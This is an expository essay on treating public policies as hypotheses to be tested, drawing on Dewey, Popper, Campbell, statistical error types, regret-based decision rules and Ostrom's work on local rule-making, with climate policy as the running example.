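# Hypothesis testing as a model for how societies respond to challenges such as climate change

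## The idea that policies are hypotheses to be tested

Hypothesis testing means stating a claim about the world, gathering observations that could count against it, and keeping or abandoning the claim depending on the results. In the twentieth century, several philosophers and social scientists took this practice as a model for politics. They saw a new law or public programme as similar to a hypothesis, because someone expects it to have a certain effect but nobody can be sure of that effect until people have lived under it for a while. Climate change is a hard case for the model because governments disagree about which measures will cut greenhouse gas emissions, and at what cost, and have no earlier problem of quite the same kind to learn from.

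A much smaller problem shows how the model works. In 1955 Connecticut counted 324 traffic deaths, a record, and its governor, Abraham Ribicoff, ordered an unprecedentedly severe crackdown on speeding. A year later the count was 284. Ribicoff said the programme had saved 40 lives, or 12.3 per cent, and called it "definitely worthwhile". In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the American psychologist Donald Campbell re-examined the figures, which he had analysed with the sociologist H. Laurence Ross. He came to think that the crackdown did some good, but that Ribicoff had credited it with too much, since deaths tend to fall after an exceptionally bad year whatever the police do.

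### The cycle and its terms

An institution here means a lasting set of formal or customary rules about what people in a society may, must or are expected to do. Speed laws, marriage, unemployment insurance and a market in permits to emit carbon dioxide are all institutions. A policy is a course of action that a government adopts, often to create or change an institution. Ribicoff's 1955 policy in Connecticut changed how strictly the police enforced the existing speed laws.

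A trial means putting an institution or policy into force somewhere, for some time, in a way that allows people to observe its results. It is the second of four steps in the trial-and-error cycle. First someone proposes an institution or a change to one, then a government tries it, then somebody judges the result, and finally the government keeps, changes or drops the institution, or another government copies it. Campbell described this last step when he wrote that modern nations should "retain, imitate, modify, or discard" their programmes according to how well these seem to work.

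The cycle can fail at any step. Whoever proposes a policy has to state what they expect it to do, because otherwise there is nothing to compare the outcome with. The policy then has to be carried out. Campbell thought the Connecticut figures worth examining only because Ribicoff had done everything he could to make sure the police enforced an unpopular measure. Judging the result requires an estimate of what would have happened without the policy, and Ribicoff went wrong here by comparing the figures only with the previous year's. Finally, someone with the power to act on a bad result has to be able to admit it without too much harm to their own position.

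The statistical vocabulary is easiest to follow in a medical example. Suppose doctors want to know whether a new drug lowers blood pressure. They recruit 200 patients and randomly give 100 the drug and the other 100 a dummy pill that looks the same. Their hypothesis, the claim they want to test, is that the drug lowers blood pressure. The null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until evidence overturns it, is that the drug makes no difference.

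Three months later, the average pressure in the drug group is somewhat lower. But two groups of a hundred people would differ a little even if both had taken the dummy pill, so the doctors work out how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one they see. If this would hardly ever happen, they reject the null hypothesis. If it would happen quite often, they do not reject it. In that case the trial has given them no good reason to believe in the drug, though it has not proved the drug useless.

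Researchers testing a drug can make two kinds of error. A Type I error is concluding that a useless drug works, for example because chance put the healthier patients in the group that took it. A Type II error is concluding that they have no evidence for a drug that does work, perhaps because they recruited too few patients to distinguish its effect from noise. A trial's power is the probability that it detects a real effect.

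Governments can make the same two kinds of error. An error of commission is adopting a policy that does not work or that nobody needed, such as an emissions tax that raises fuel bills without reducing emissions. An error of omission is failing to adopt a policy that would have worked or that people needed. If the null hypothesis is "no effect" or "no need", commission corresponds to Type I and omission to Type II. If a parliament instead assumed that action was needed and demanded proof before leaving emissions alone, wrongly doing nothing would be the Type I error.

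### Dewey's working hypotheses

The best-known phrase for this idea comes from the American philosopher John Dewey, who argued in the last chapter of *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that people should treat policies and proposals for social action as "working hypotheses" rather than as programmes to carry out to the letter. Policies would be experimental in the sense that people would constantly observe their consequences, with proper equipment, and readily revise them. Dewey also argued that social scientists should treat their general concepts and theories as tools of inquiry, which they shape and test in use.

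Dewey said that he had in mind "a certain logic of method", not primarily laboratory experiments. He did not ask for control groups or random assignment. He wanted supporters of a proposal to hold it provisionally and expect to correct it, as scientists do.

He opposed what he called absolutistic thinking. Someone committed to "individualism" or "collectivism" as a doctrine, he argued, chooses a programme before looking at any particular problem, and so never has to find out what that problem requires. In climate policy, for example, a person who believes that markets always do better will favour a price on carbon, and a person who believes that the state always does better will favour direct regulation. Both can reach these positions without looking at the effects of past carbon prices and regulations.

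Dewey thought doctrine could not replace observation, for two reasons. First, consequences vary with time, place and technology, so an arrangement that suits one situation may be unfit for another. Second, knowledge about society changes society. If people understood the laws behind booms and slumps, he wrote, they would at once look for ways to dampen the swing. He therefore compared social laws to the laws of engineering, which specify the means needed for a certain result but not which result to seek.

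Dewey wanted experts to discover and publish facts but not to frame policy, because a class of experts loses touch with the needs it is supposed to serve. In his comparison, the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. On this account, the third step of the cycle cannot be purely technical, because part of the evidence consists of complaints that only the people who live under a policy can supply. Dewey expected people to keep disagreeing about which policy to try next, but he thought fewer of them would hold opinions formed without evidence.

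### Popper's piecemeal engineering

The philosopher of science Karl Popper reached a similar position out of concern about totalitarianism. He wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944–45) and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) largely in New Zealand during the Second World War, and regarded them as his "war effort" against totalitarianism, according to the article *Karl Popper* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He contrasted utopian engineering, which starts from a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilds everything to match, with piecemeal engineering, which reforms one institution at a time and corrects it in the light of results. The piecemeal engineer looks for the most urgent evils and works from modest blueprints "for single institutions", such as health insurance and arbitration courts (Popper, quoted in J. McKenzie Alexander's *We can work it out*, 2024).

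Popper's central argument for small changes is that they let a government learn which policies work. In a passage of *The Poverty of Historicism* that Econlib reproduces, the piecemeal engineer compares the results he expected with the results he got, and avoids any reform so complex that he could no longer "disentangle causes and effects". Suppose a government introduces a carbon tax, a subsidy for electric heating and a schedule for closing coal plants in the same year, and emissions then fall for no other reason. Any one of the measures, any two, or all three may have worked, so the government does not know which to extend and which to scrap. Had it introduced only one measure, it could have attributed the fall to that measure. A utopian engineer who changes hundreds of institutions at once can see whether life has become better or worse, but learns almost nothing about why.

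In a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and Reality in Society*, Popper argued against the view that only large experiments can teach us about a large society. The blogger leontrolski reproduced the lecture in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022). Popper agreed that socialism in one isolated village would be a poor test, because people want to know how things work under normal conditions. But a new kind of life insurance, a new tax or a new penal reform is tested under normal conditions. Its effects spread through the whole country, while most other institutions stay in place. "Piecemeal" therefore refers to how much a reformer changes at a time, not how many people the change affects, so a national carbon tax would count as piecemeal.

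Popper's distinction between piecemeal and utopian engineering depends more on attitude than on the size of a reform. Wout Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, points out that Popper set no upper limit on the scope of a piecemeal reform. The piecemeal engineer keeps an open mind about how far a reform will have to go, while the utopian has decided beforehand that a complete reconstruction is both possible and necessary. The distinction can be hard to apply to actual cases, as Popper's own judgments show. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, at the time of writing he counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, though the Soviet five-year plans now look like the standard example of utopian engineering.

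The lecture's other arguments concern politics more than inference. Mistakes in one institution do limited damage, and people can correct them without losing the will to reform. Citizens agree more readily that an evil exists than on what an ideal society would look like, so piecemeal reform can proceed by consent. Utopian reform takes a long time and hurts many people on the way, so its leaders must ignore complaints, including those that would have shown them whether the plan was working. This last argument is close to Dewey's point about the shoe, since both men thought that a government that silences the people under a policy destroys its evidence of how well the policy works.

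Popper saw this as the method of science applied to politics, "a readiness to learn from mistakes". The parallel is looser than he suggested. Oseni Taiwo Afisi (2020), in *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*, reports Michael Freeman's observation that Popper urged scientists to make bold conjectures but reformers to be cautious. Afisi also relays Gurol Irzik's complaint that making one change at a time is too slow for a country with many problems, while Alexander objects that some problems are too intertwined to solve singly. Even if both objections are right, the more things a government changes at once, the less it can learn from the outcome about any one of them, unless it has another way to separate their effects.

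### Campbell's experimenting society

Dewey and Popper described an attitude, but Campbell wanted procedures for testing policies, and he had noticed why governments avoid them. Politicians have to promise that a reform will succeed in order to get it adopted, so an honest evaluation can only embarrass them. "There is safety under the cloak of ignorance", he wrote in the 1969 paper. He proposed that governments instead commit themselves to the seriousness of a problem and announce that they would try Policy A for five years and, if nothing had improved significantly, move to Policy B. Officials could then survive the failure of Policy A, because their job would be to keep trying policies until one worked. The same announcement would suit a climate target, which would stay fixed while each measure was on trial.

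Two years later he sketched a whole society on these lines. Campbell, in *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (a paper of 1971 that reached print in its original form only in 1991), described a society that would vigorously try out solutions to recurrent problems, evaluate the outcomes without flattery, and move on when a reform proved ineffective or harmful. It would be:

- active, with a bias towards trying an innovation over commissioning a long study first;
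- honest, so that officials report bad results as openly as good ones;
- nondogmatic about its goals and methods when evidence or criticism tells against them;
- scientific, in the sense that planners use the results of a programme to check the theory behind it;
- accountable, with public records that outsiders can recount and reanalyse, and courts in which citizens can sue the government;
- decentralised, so that different units try different things and check for themselves whatever they borrow from one another;
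- as careful about means as about ends, since improvement never reaches a final state and each step must itself be an improvement;
- responsive to popular preferences, voluntary as far as the common good allows, and equal in the weight it gives to each person.

The fourth trait distinguishes Campbell's idea from an older notion of scientific planning, in which planners take a theory as established, design a society from it and carry out the design. He saw this approach in Marxist states and among Western economists and operations researchers. Such a plan may rest on excellent science, but nobody uses the outcome to test the science. For the same reason, he gave social scientists a modest role, mainly to establish what a programme had done. The political process would decide what to try and how to weigh conflicting results.

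"We do not have such a society today", he wrote. He named seven countries where he saw political forces moving in that direction, including Finland, Chile and Czechoslovakia, but he thought such a society might never come about because organisations resist change and administrators fear measurement. He also told his fellow methodologists to stay open to opposing the experimenting society if its dangers turned out to outweigh its attractions.

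### What societies do and what they should do

This literature contains both a descriptive claim, that societies respond to problems by a cycle of trial and error, and a normative claim, that they should. The two claims need different evidence. Popper made both in the same lecture. He said that we are making social experiments "all the time" and that it would be a happy change if politicians began to look for their own mistakes. The second remark implies that politicians were not yet looking for their mistakes, so the experiments were only part of the cycle.

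Campbell argued that all societies try out reforms, but that none had yet organised itself to evaluate the outcomes adequately, and that governments continued or ended programmes on other grounds. He warned in the 1969 paper that good intentions had been around for so long that many people might believe the experimental stage had already arrived. On his account, the first two steps of the cycle are common everywhere but the third, evaluation, is rare, so the fourth has little to do with results. His evidence was a handful of reviews of American social programmes, most of them from the 1960s. This is enough to refute a sweeping claim that societies test their policies, for that time and place, but not to settle the matter for every country since.

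Popper's examples help to show where the descriptive claim is strongest. He counted a person who opens a new shop as a social experimenter. The shopkeeper soon has to judge whether the shop is working, because the takings arrive every evening and any loss is the shopkeeper's own. A minister who introduces a subsidy is also running a trial, but may never be made to judge it, because the minister may wait years for a result, can influence which figures the ministry publishes, and personally loses no money if the subsidy fails.

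The claim that societies should go through the whole cycle is worth arguing about because they already manage some of it, but not all. Dewey and Campbell both wrote mainly as advocates, though Campbell set a limit on his advocacy. When American elementary schools took up the "new math", there was no experimental evidence that it was better than the old, because it had made the existing achievement tests irrelevant. Campbell still held that the lack of a good test is no argument against trying a new programme unless a superior alternative is available.

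## How a social trial resembles a scientific test and where it differs

Suppose a government pays households to replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps and wants to know whether the subsidy cuts emissions. Each part of a drug trial has a counterpart in this policy.

| Part of a test | Drug trial | Heat-pump subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The drug lowers blood pressure | The subsidy leads households to burn less gas |
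| Intervention | Doctors give patients the drug | The government pays the subsidy |
| Prediction | After three months, pressure is lower in the drug group | After three years, gas use has fallen more in districts with the subsidy |
| Control | Patients who take a dummy pill | Similar districts without the subsidy |
| Verdict | Doctors reject the null hypothesis, or do not | The government extends, changes or ends the subsidy |
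| Replication | Another hospital repeats the trial | Another region introduces the subsidy |

In practice, most parts of a social trial are weaker than their counterparts in a scientific test. Many policies start without a hypothesis. Huitema, Jordan and colleagues (2018), in *Policy experimentation*, report that of 180 projects Dutch water authorities listed as experiments, only 14 had an intervention theory, meaning a statement of how the measure should produce its result. For the other 166, officials had not stated an expectation against which to check the results.

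Social trials often lack a control too. Schickore, in *Controlled Experiments*, calls control a key ingredient of experimentation and suggests that an intervention without it may not be a genuine experiment. If every district gets the heat-pump subsidy at once, researchers must find a substitute for the untreated comparison group, such as a neighbouring country, and most threats to valid inference arise at this step.

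A drug trial assesses the drug, and a regulator decides separately whether doctors may prescribe it. In contrast, a single ministry may design a subsidy, evaluate it and decide its future. Replication is also looser, because a second region usually adopts a policy when the first result looks promising, not to check that result. This is risky because later, more definitive trials overturn 50 to 80 per cent of positive results from initial clinical studies, according to reviews cited by the evaluation specialists at Straight Talk on Evidence.

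### Bundles, and people who react

A heat-pump subsidy consists of a payment, rules about which homes qualify, a list of approved installers, a form and an advertising campaign. If gas use does not fall, the payment may be too small, the installers too few or the form too long. The failure shows that the subsidy did not work in that place, but not which part to change. Popper's advice to reform one institution at a time does not solve this problem, because a single institution has many parts.

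Scientists have the same problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that a hypothesis yields predictions only together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or an assumption is wrong, but not which. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, remarks that econometricians find this so obvious that they rarely discuss it. The difference is one of degree, in how long it takes to check a suspect assumption. A chemist who suspects an impure reagent can buy a new bottle and repeat the experiment the same week, while a ministry that suspects the form may need another three years to find out.

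A successful trial can mislead in the same way. Huitema and colleagues describe research that found that pilot schemes under Britain's New Labour governments often received extra resources to raise their chances of success. A good result from such a pilot reflected both the scheme and the extra resources, which the ordinary version would not have.

Unlike molecules, people learn about the policy and change their behaviour. Dewey argued that knowledge about society changes society, and he expected each change to call for new methods of regulation, "and so on without end".

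Households react to the trial as well as to the subsidy. If they know the payment will end after three years, some will bring forward a purchase they would have made later, and the trial will overstate the effect of a permanent subsidy. If they expect a more generous scheme to follow, some will wait, and the trial will understate it. Doctors avoid much of this by giving the control group a dummy pill, so that patients do not know which group they are in, but a government cannot hide from households whether they are receiving a subsidy.

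Even talking about a policy can change its prospects. Huitema and colleagues summarise a study of the eroding coast of Aquitaine, in south-west France, where the national government paid volunteer communities to consider moving buildings inland. Although this was only a thought experiment, the researchers found that discussing the idea made it more acceptable locally. A later survey of whether people in Aquitaine would accept such a move would partly measure the effect of those discussions.

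### The trial is also the treatment

In a drug trial a few hundred people take the risk, and if the drug works, millions may benefit later. A national heat-pump subsidy isn't tested on a small group first. While it is being tried, the government spends money, households replace their heating systems, and people who dislike the result have to live with it. One of the few Aquitaine municipalities that volunteered asked that its people be "pioneers, not Guinea pigs".

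A government can reduce the stakes by trying a policy on part of the population. Manski's rule is to choose the share that minimises the maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the result a government gets and the best result it could have got had it known the truth. Suppose the existing policy cuts emissions by 5 units, and a new one would cut them by between 2 and 10. If the government keeps the old policy everywhere and the new one would have cut 10, its regret is 5. If it switches everywhere and the new one cuts only 2, its regret is 3. Following the rule, the government would put five-eighths of the country under the new policy, and its regret would be just under 2 in either case.

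Splitting the country in this way also creates a comparison group. But the rule assumes that what one person receives does not affect anyone else, and some climate policies break that assumption. If only five-eighths of a country has a carbon price, some factories may move production to the rest. The gap in emissions between the two parts will then overstate how much the price reduces emissions overall.

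### Doing nothing is also a policy

A physicist who finds the evidence weak can leave a question open for thirty years, but a government that does so keeps the existing rules in force, and their consequences continue. The conventions of hypothesis testing obscure the fact that keeping those rules is a choice. Manski notes that when a medical trial compares an innovation with the standard treatment and fails to reject the null hypothesis, the usual recommendation is to keep the standard treatment. An inconclusive trial therefore has the same practical effect as one showing that the standard treatment is better.

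In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) propose giving a policymaker three options: adopt the policy, reject it, or declare "we do not know yet" and pay for another study. They use worst-case regret to calculate from the first study how much a second would be worth. They applied the method to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout of each programme. Another study was worth about $3,500 for the median programme, because the existing evidence was good enough, but the mean was $310,000. If a study cost $500,000, it would be worth the money for only three of the programmes.

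Epanomeritakis and Viviano's calculation counts the cost of the study but not the benefits people lose while waiting for its results. They say this is reasonable when the wait is short compared with the period over which the policy matters. It is less reasonable for policies that cut emissions, because much of the carbon dioxide a country emits during a ten-year study stays in the atmosphere long after the study ends.

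### How many adopted reforms work

Suppose a government properly tests 100 proposed reforms, of which 10 work. Its trials detect half of the reforms that work (a power of 0.5) and pass one useless reform in twenty by chance (a false-positive rate of 0.05). On average, 5 of the 10 working reforms and 4.5 of the 90 useless ones pass. If the government adopts every reform that passes, only about 53 per cent of those it adopts will work.

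Many people would expect 95 per cent, because each reform passed a test with a 5 per cent error rate. But 5 per cent is the share of useless reforms that pass, not the share of passing reforms that are useless, and the second number depends on how many useless reforms entered the trials. John Ioannidis made this point about medicine in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2019), a reprint of a paper from 2005. If R is the number of working proposals for each useless one, then

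share of passing reforms that work = (power × R) / (power × R + false-positive rate).

Here R is 10/90. Running larger trials to raise the power to 0.8 increases the share to 64 per cent. If half the proposals worked, the share would be 91 per cent even with the original, smaller trials.

Assuming that ten reforms in 100 really work is pessimistic but not absurd. According to Straight Talk on Evidence, a US federal institute tested 90 education programmes in randomised trials, with results between 2002 and 2013, and close to 90 per cent showed weak or no positive effects. The pass rate in the hypothetical example is similar, at 9.5 reforms in 100. For job and training programmes tested by the Department of Labor, about 75 per cent showed weak or no effects. With the same power and false-positive rate as in the example, a pass rate of 25 per cent would mean that about 44 programmes in 100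 really worked, including nearly nine in ten of those that passed.

These counts may not be typical of all policies. In *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, the sociologist Peter Rossi offered a half-joking "Zinc Law" that only programmes likely to fail get evaluated. If sponsors see no reason to test a programme that obviously works, the tested ones will be less effective on average than the rest. The American figures also come from education and job training, so they give little guidance on how often a carbon price or a building code works.

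### How sure a government needs to be

A reform with a 53 per cent chance of working may still be worth adopting. Suppose that adopting a working policy gains B compared with not adopting it, and adopting a useless one loses C. If the probability that the policy works is p, adoption brings an average gain of pB and an average loss of (1 − p)C. The gain is larger when

p > C / (B + C).

If a working heat-pump subsidy would gain £3 billion and a useless one would waste £1 billion, the government should adopt the subsidy when it is more than 25 per cent sure that it works. A government that insists on 95 per cent certainty is acting as though the loss from a useless reform (C) were 19 times the gain from a working one (B). In the example, a reform that passed its trial is worth adopting as long as C is less than about 1.1 times B. An untested reform from the same pool has a 10 per cent chance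 of working, so it is worth adopting only if B is more than nine times C.

Manski argues on similar grounds that conventional significance tests are a poor way to choose policies. Testing theory does not justify allowing a 5 per cent chance of one error and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of the other, and it takes no account of how much harm each error does. The economist Aleksey Tetenov worked out which preferences would justify the convention for a planner who has no probabilities to go on and guards against the worst case. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reports his result that a 5 per cent test suits a planner who gives about 102 times as much weight to the regret from wrongly adopting a policy as to the regret from wrongly rejecting one. For a 1 per cent test the ratio is about 970. Both ratios are larger than 19 because they were calculated for a different question, but few governments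 would defend any of the three.

*Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) argues that weighing expected gains and losses is not necessarily better than significance testing, and that scientists should choose between them according to their circumstances. This advice is reasonable for someone deciding what to publish, but it helps a government less, because the country bears the gains and losses whichever method the government uses.

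Strict tests are easier to justify when the person proposing a policy profits from it. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) describes a model, also by Tetenov, in which a proponent knows more than the regulator about a treatment and decides whether to pay for a trial. Suppose the trial costs £5 million and approval is worth £100 million to the company. If harmful treatments have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, a company that knows its product is harmful cannot expect to profit from running the trial. The strict test therefore discourages companies from proposing treatments they know are harmful. The same reasoning would justify a high standard of proof when a company asks for a subsidy for its own carbon-capture plant.

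### The burden of proof in climate policy

Whoever bears the burden of proof must produce evidence before a decision goes their way. Huitema and colleagues think that since the era of large-scale planning ended, governments have been expected not to intervene unless they can show that intervention is warranted. For climate policy, this means showing both that emissions need to fall and that a particular measure would reduce them. A person can be 95 per cent sure of the first and only 50 per cent sure of the second. If the two are independent, the probability that the measure is both needed and effective is about 48 per cent, which is enough to justify it when B is somewhat larger than C.

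Opponents of a measure can therefore dispute the need, the effectiveness, or the sizes of B and C, and evidence on one of these does not settle the others. A short trial that the government can end cheaply lowers the certainty required because it reduces C. Irreversible harm from warming also lowers it, by raising B.

Some people doubt that anyone can put a probability on such things. Manski notes that climate scientists run several dozen models and have no agreed way to identify the best one. He and two colleagues therefore treated each credible model as possibly correct and looked for the climate policy with the smallest maximum regret, weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In the simplest case, where the only choice is whether to adopt a policy, the worst regret is C for adopting and B for not adopting. The rule then favours adoption whenever B is larger,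 without requiring proof from either side.

### The Challenger launch and the null hypothesis

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The night before, according to *Astronomy*, engineers had warned that the cold could weaken the O-rings, the seals in the joints of its booster rockets. The political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann used the disaster to build a theory of how organisations fail. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) covers both Type I and Type II errors, because an agency such as NASA can launch an unsafe shuttle or cancel the launch of a safe one.

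Heimann's null hypothesis was that NASA should abort the mission. Launching an unsafe shuttle was then a Type I error, and cancelling a safe launch was a Type II error. He argued that, given what NASA knew, it was better to risk cancelling a safe launch than launching an unsafe shuttle, even if the chance of disaster was remote. The adoption threshold leads to the same conclusion. If losing the shuttle and its crew is 99 times as bad as a timely launch is good, NASA should launch only when it is more than 99 per cent sure that the shuttle is safe.

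Dholakia-Lehenbauer and Elliott (2012), in *Decisionmaking, Risk, and Uncertainty*, applied this scheme to climate change. Their null hypothesis was that no action or incremental action was the right course, as opposed to "dramatic action", meaning emissions cuts of 75 to 90 per cent. The article appeared in the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It reflects the debate of its time and, for instance, lists the view that solar cycles cause most of the warming as one position among several.

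This reverses Heimann's labels, which they partly acknowledge in a footnote. The last row of the table below applies NASA's null hypothesis, "unsafe until shown otherwise", to emissions.

| Case | Null hypothesis | Type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heimann, Challenger | Abort the launch | Launching an unsafe shuttle | Cancelling a safe launch |
| Dholakia-Lehenbauer and Elliott, climate | Take no action or mild action | Making drastic cuts that nobody needed | Failing to make cuts that people needed |
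| Climate with NASA's null hypothesis | Cut emissions | Failing to make cuts that people needed | Making drastic cuts that nobody needed |

The last two rows show the same outcomes under different labels. Researchers conventionally limit the Type I error rate to 5 per cent and tolerate a higher Type II error rate, so whoever chooses the null hypothesis decides which mistake is guarded against more strictly. The terms "error of commission" and "error of omission" do not depend on that choice, because adopting an unnecessary policy is an error of commission under either null hypothesis.

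Dholakia-Lehenbauer and Elliott justified their choice by saying that in both cases the null hypothesis was the administratively "conservative" approach. But aborting a launch is conservative in two senses, because it leaves things as they are and avoids physical danger. With emissions the two senses conflict, because leaving policy as it is means continuing to change the atmosphere.

They also used Heimann's comparison of serial systems, in which every unit must approve a proposal, with parallel systems, in which one unit's approval can be enough. Suppose three offices review policies independently, and each misjudges 10 per cent of policies, good or bad. If all three must approve, they let through 0.1 per cent of bad policies but block 27 per cent of good ones. If one approval is enough, they block 0.1 per cent of good policies but let through 27 per cent of bad ones.

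Dholakia-Lehenbauer and Elliott conclude that serial systems are better when both errors matter, and they see a rough version of one in the American separation of powers. Their premises do not support this conclusion, because a serial system makes fewer errors of commission but more errors of omission. They say elsewhere that they cannot tell which error is worse for climate, and they judge the adverse consequences of the two to be roughly equal. If that means B and C are about equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the system with more vetoes has no general advantage.

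### Refuting, updating and selecting

People who say that societies "test" their policies may mean refutation in Popper's sense, in which a policy is a tentative conjecture and an outcome that contradicts it is a reason to give it up. This requires a clear prediction and agreement on what would count as failure. Huitema and colleagues cite the political scientists Davis Bobrow and John Dryzek, who thought that experiments suit only problems that are well structured, fairly static and easy to break into parts, with agreed criteria. Climate change as a whole does not fit this description, though a narrower question, such as whether a subsidy reduces gas use, may come close.

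Testing can also mean updating a probability. In the example of 100 reforms, a positive trial raised the chance that a reform worked from 10 per cent to 53 per cent, and a negative one lowered it to between 5 and 6 per cent. Neither result proved or refuted that the reform worked. This kind of testing works better with noisy evidence and gives the probability p needed for the adoption threshold, but it requires a starting probability, and opponents in a political dispute will start from different ones.

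In the remaining version, selection, a society tries many variants at once and keeps those that do best. Ansell and Bartenberger (2016), in *Varieties of experimentalism*, call this Darwinian experimentation and distinguish it from controlled experimentation, which aims to isolate a cause. In their comparison, reproduced in *Understanding how city networks are leveraging climate action*, Darwinian experimentation puts variety ahead of control, and most variants are expected to fail. Ellerman (2014), in *Parallel experimentation*, describes how it could work, with several groups pursuing a common goal in partial isolation, comparing results, and adopting one another's successful practices.

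A society can select a variant that works without knowing why it works, so it matters less that the effects of bundled measures are hard to separate. A city can copy another city's whole cycling scheme without finding out which part of it got people out of their cars. But the more variants are tried, the more likely it is that the best result was due to luck.

Ansell and Bartenberger's other category, generative experimentation, means improving one design repeatedly until it works. The people running it have little tolerance for failure because they are supposed to make the design succeed, and success often means satisfying the people with a stake in it. A city that adjusts its heat-pump scheme every few months in response to bad results may end up with a good scheme, but those changes will prevent it from learning what would have happened without the scheme.

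A government can combine these methods. It might let twenty cities design their own schemes, allow each to improve its scheme for two years, and then run a controlled trial of the most promising one in ten new cities. If the scheme looked good only because its city was lucky, the luck is unlikely to recur in the new cities.

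## Where institutional trials come from

A society can select only among institutions that somebody has tried. New ones come from states and provinces that write their own laws, from cities, from groups that share a fishery or a canal, and from national governments that test a measure in a few districts.

### States as laboratories

In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that stopped people from opening an ice business without a state licence. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in dissent that one brave state, with its citizens' consent, could "serve as a laboratory" for new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, find earlier versions of this idea in James Bryce (1888) and Harold Laski (1921). Judges have since used Brandeis's version to defend state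 choices on matters from medical marijuana to gun-free school zones.

The phrase "without risk to the rest of the country" is often untrue. When California regulates car emissions, manufacturers in Detroit have to build cleaner cars for everyone or lose the Californian market, as Democracy Journal's *Living Under Someone Else's Law* points out. People in Ohio live with a rule they never voted on. The spillover also spoils the comparison, because Ohio's cars have changed too and no longer show what would have happened without the rule.

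Non-federal countries also run local trials. Cai and Treisman cite a 2003 survey that found "well over 100" pilot schemes in Britain in the previous five years, including payments to teenagers who stayed in school (15 areas) and advisers who helped single parents find work (eight areas). The survey's author worried that the government might run out of untouched places for new trials. China's central government has long relied on local pilots too. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, accordingly compare experiments by their rigor and by the level of government that runs them, without assuming that the states are the natural place for them.

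In the US federal system, each of the fifty states can try a policy without asking permission, but the states do not always come up with their policies independently. Republicans won full control of Iowa's government in 2016 and soon rewrote its rules for public-sector unions, drawing heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative-leaning organisation that supplies model bills. If thirty legislatures pass versions of the same model bill, the country gets many trials of one policy but very little variety in the policies it tries.

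### Ostrom's count of possible rules

In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that every policy is an experiment because nobody can work out the best one in advance. She studied common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests, irrigation canals and the atmosphere, which are hard to fence off and which each user depletes. She and her colleagues identified, from hundreds of case studies, seven types of rule that people use to manage these resources.

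| Type of rule | What it settles | Example from a fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Who may use the resource | Only residents of nearby villages may fish |
| Position | What roles exist | The group appoints a guard |
| Authority | What people in each role may do | Each boat keeps to its assigned spot |
| Scope | Which outcomes are allowed | Nobody may take fish from a breeding area |
| Aggregation | How individual actions combine | Fishers must work in teams |
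| Information | What people must know or report | Fishers record their catch |
| Payoff | What actions cost or earn | Rule-breakers pay a fine |

If a community considered just five options for each of the seven types of rule, it would have 78,125 possible combinations. (Ostrom's article prints 75,525, apparently by mistake.) An analyst who assessed ten a day would need 21 years. The real number is far higher, because Ostrom's team found 27 boundary rules in use. They also found eight formulas for sharing out a resource and 14 bases for applying them, which could produce 112 authority rules. With 25 boundary rules, 100 authority rules and five options for each of the other types, there are about 7.8 million combinations.

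An analyst also cannot assess the rules one at a time and add up the results, because the effect of one rule depends on the others. If a village lets fewer people fish, fewer people are tempted to break the rules, but there are fewer people to notice when someone does, and less money for a guard. The effects also depend on the fish and the village, so an analyst would have to repeat the work for each place.

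This shows that nobody can prove a set of rules to be the best, but analysis is still useful, since a sensible person would discard most of the 7.8 million combinations at a glance. Ostrom's evidence also supports some general advice. No particular rule was associated with better results across her cases, but groups with no boundary rule, or no authority rule, consistently did badly.

Her evidence also shows that users try rules that experts overlook and avoid some that experts recommend. Edella Schlager, one of her colleagues, examined 33 groups of coastal fishers who had rules for their fishery. None of them used the remedy economists most often proposed, a quota on each person's catch. They regulated where, when and with what equipment people fished. A quota works only if somebody can estimate the total stock, which is hard in a coastal fishery, whereas anyone can see when a boat is in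 the wrong place.

### Many local trials at once

Ostrom concluded that many groups searching in parallel will probably find better rules over the long run than one central authority. Local users know the resource and their neighbours. They see the results early, as when a fisher notices the catch shrinking. They also have to enforce the rules themselves, so they tend to choose ones that make cheating obvious.

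Her remaining argument is about redundancy. Suppose any new set of rules has a 30 per cent chance of ruining a fishery, and a country has ten fisheries. If the ministry imposes one set of rules on all ten, and the rules fail or succeed everywhere alike, the country has a 30 per cent chance of losing all ten. If each fishery picks its own rules and the failures are independent, that chance is about six in a million. The expected number of ruined fisheries is three in both cases, but with ten separate trials the country almost certainly has a working set of rules to copy.

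Ostrom listed eight limits of leaving everything to local users. Some groups never organise, and others choose rules that destroy the resource before they can correct the mistake. A local elite may write the rules for its own benefit. Groups may keep rules that work only tolerably well, exclude people by ethnicity or caste, lack scientific knowledge, or fight their neighbours over territory. A group that uses part of a large resource has no reason to hold back if it cannot stop others from taking what it leaves.

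That final limit matters most for climate change. A village that ruins its own fishery suffers the consequences, but a city that cuts its emissions gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Delay also weakens the argument for local trials. Ostrom noted that trial and error may not give quick feedback when the effects of human action take a long time to appear. A city can learn within a few years whether a scheme reduced driving, but it can't tell from its own weather whether this helped the climate.

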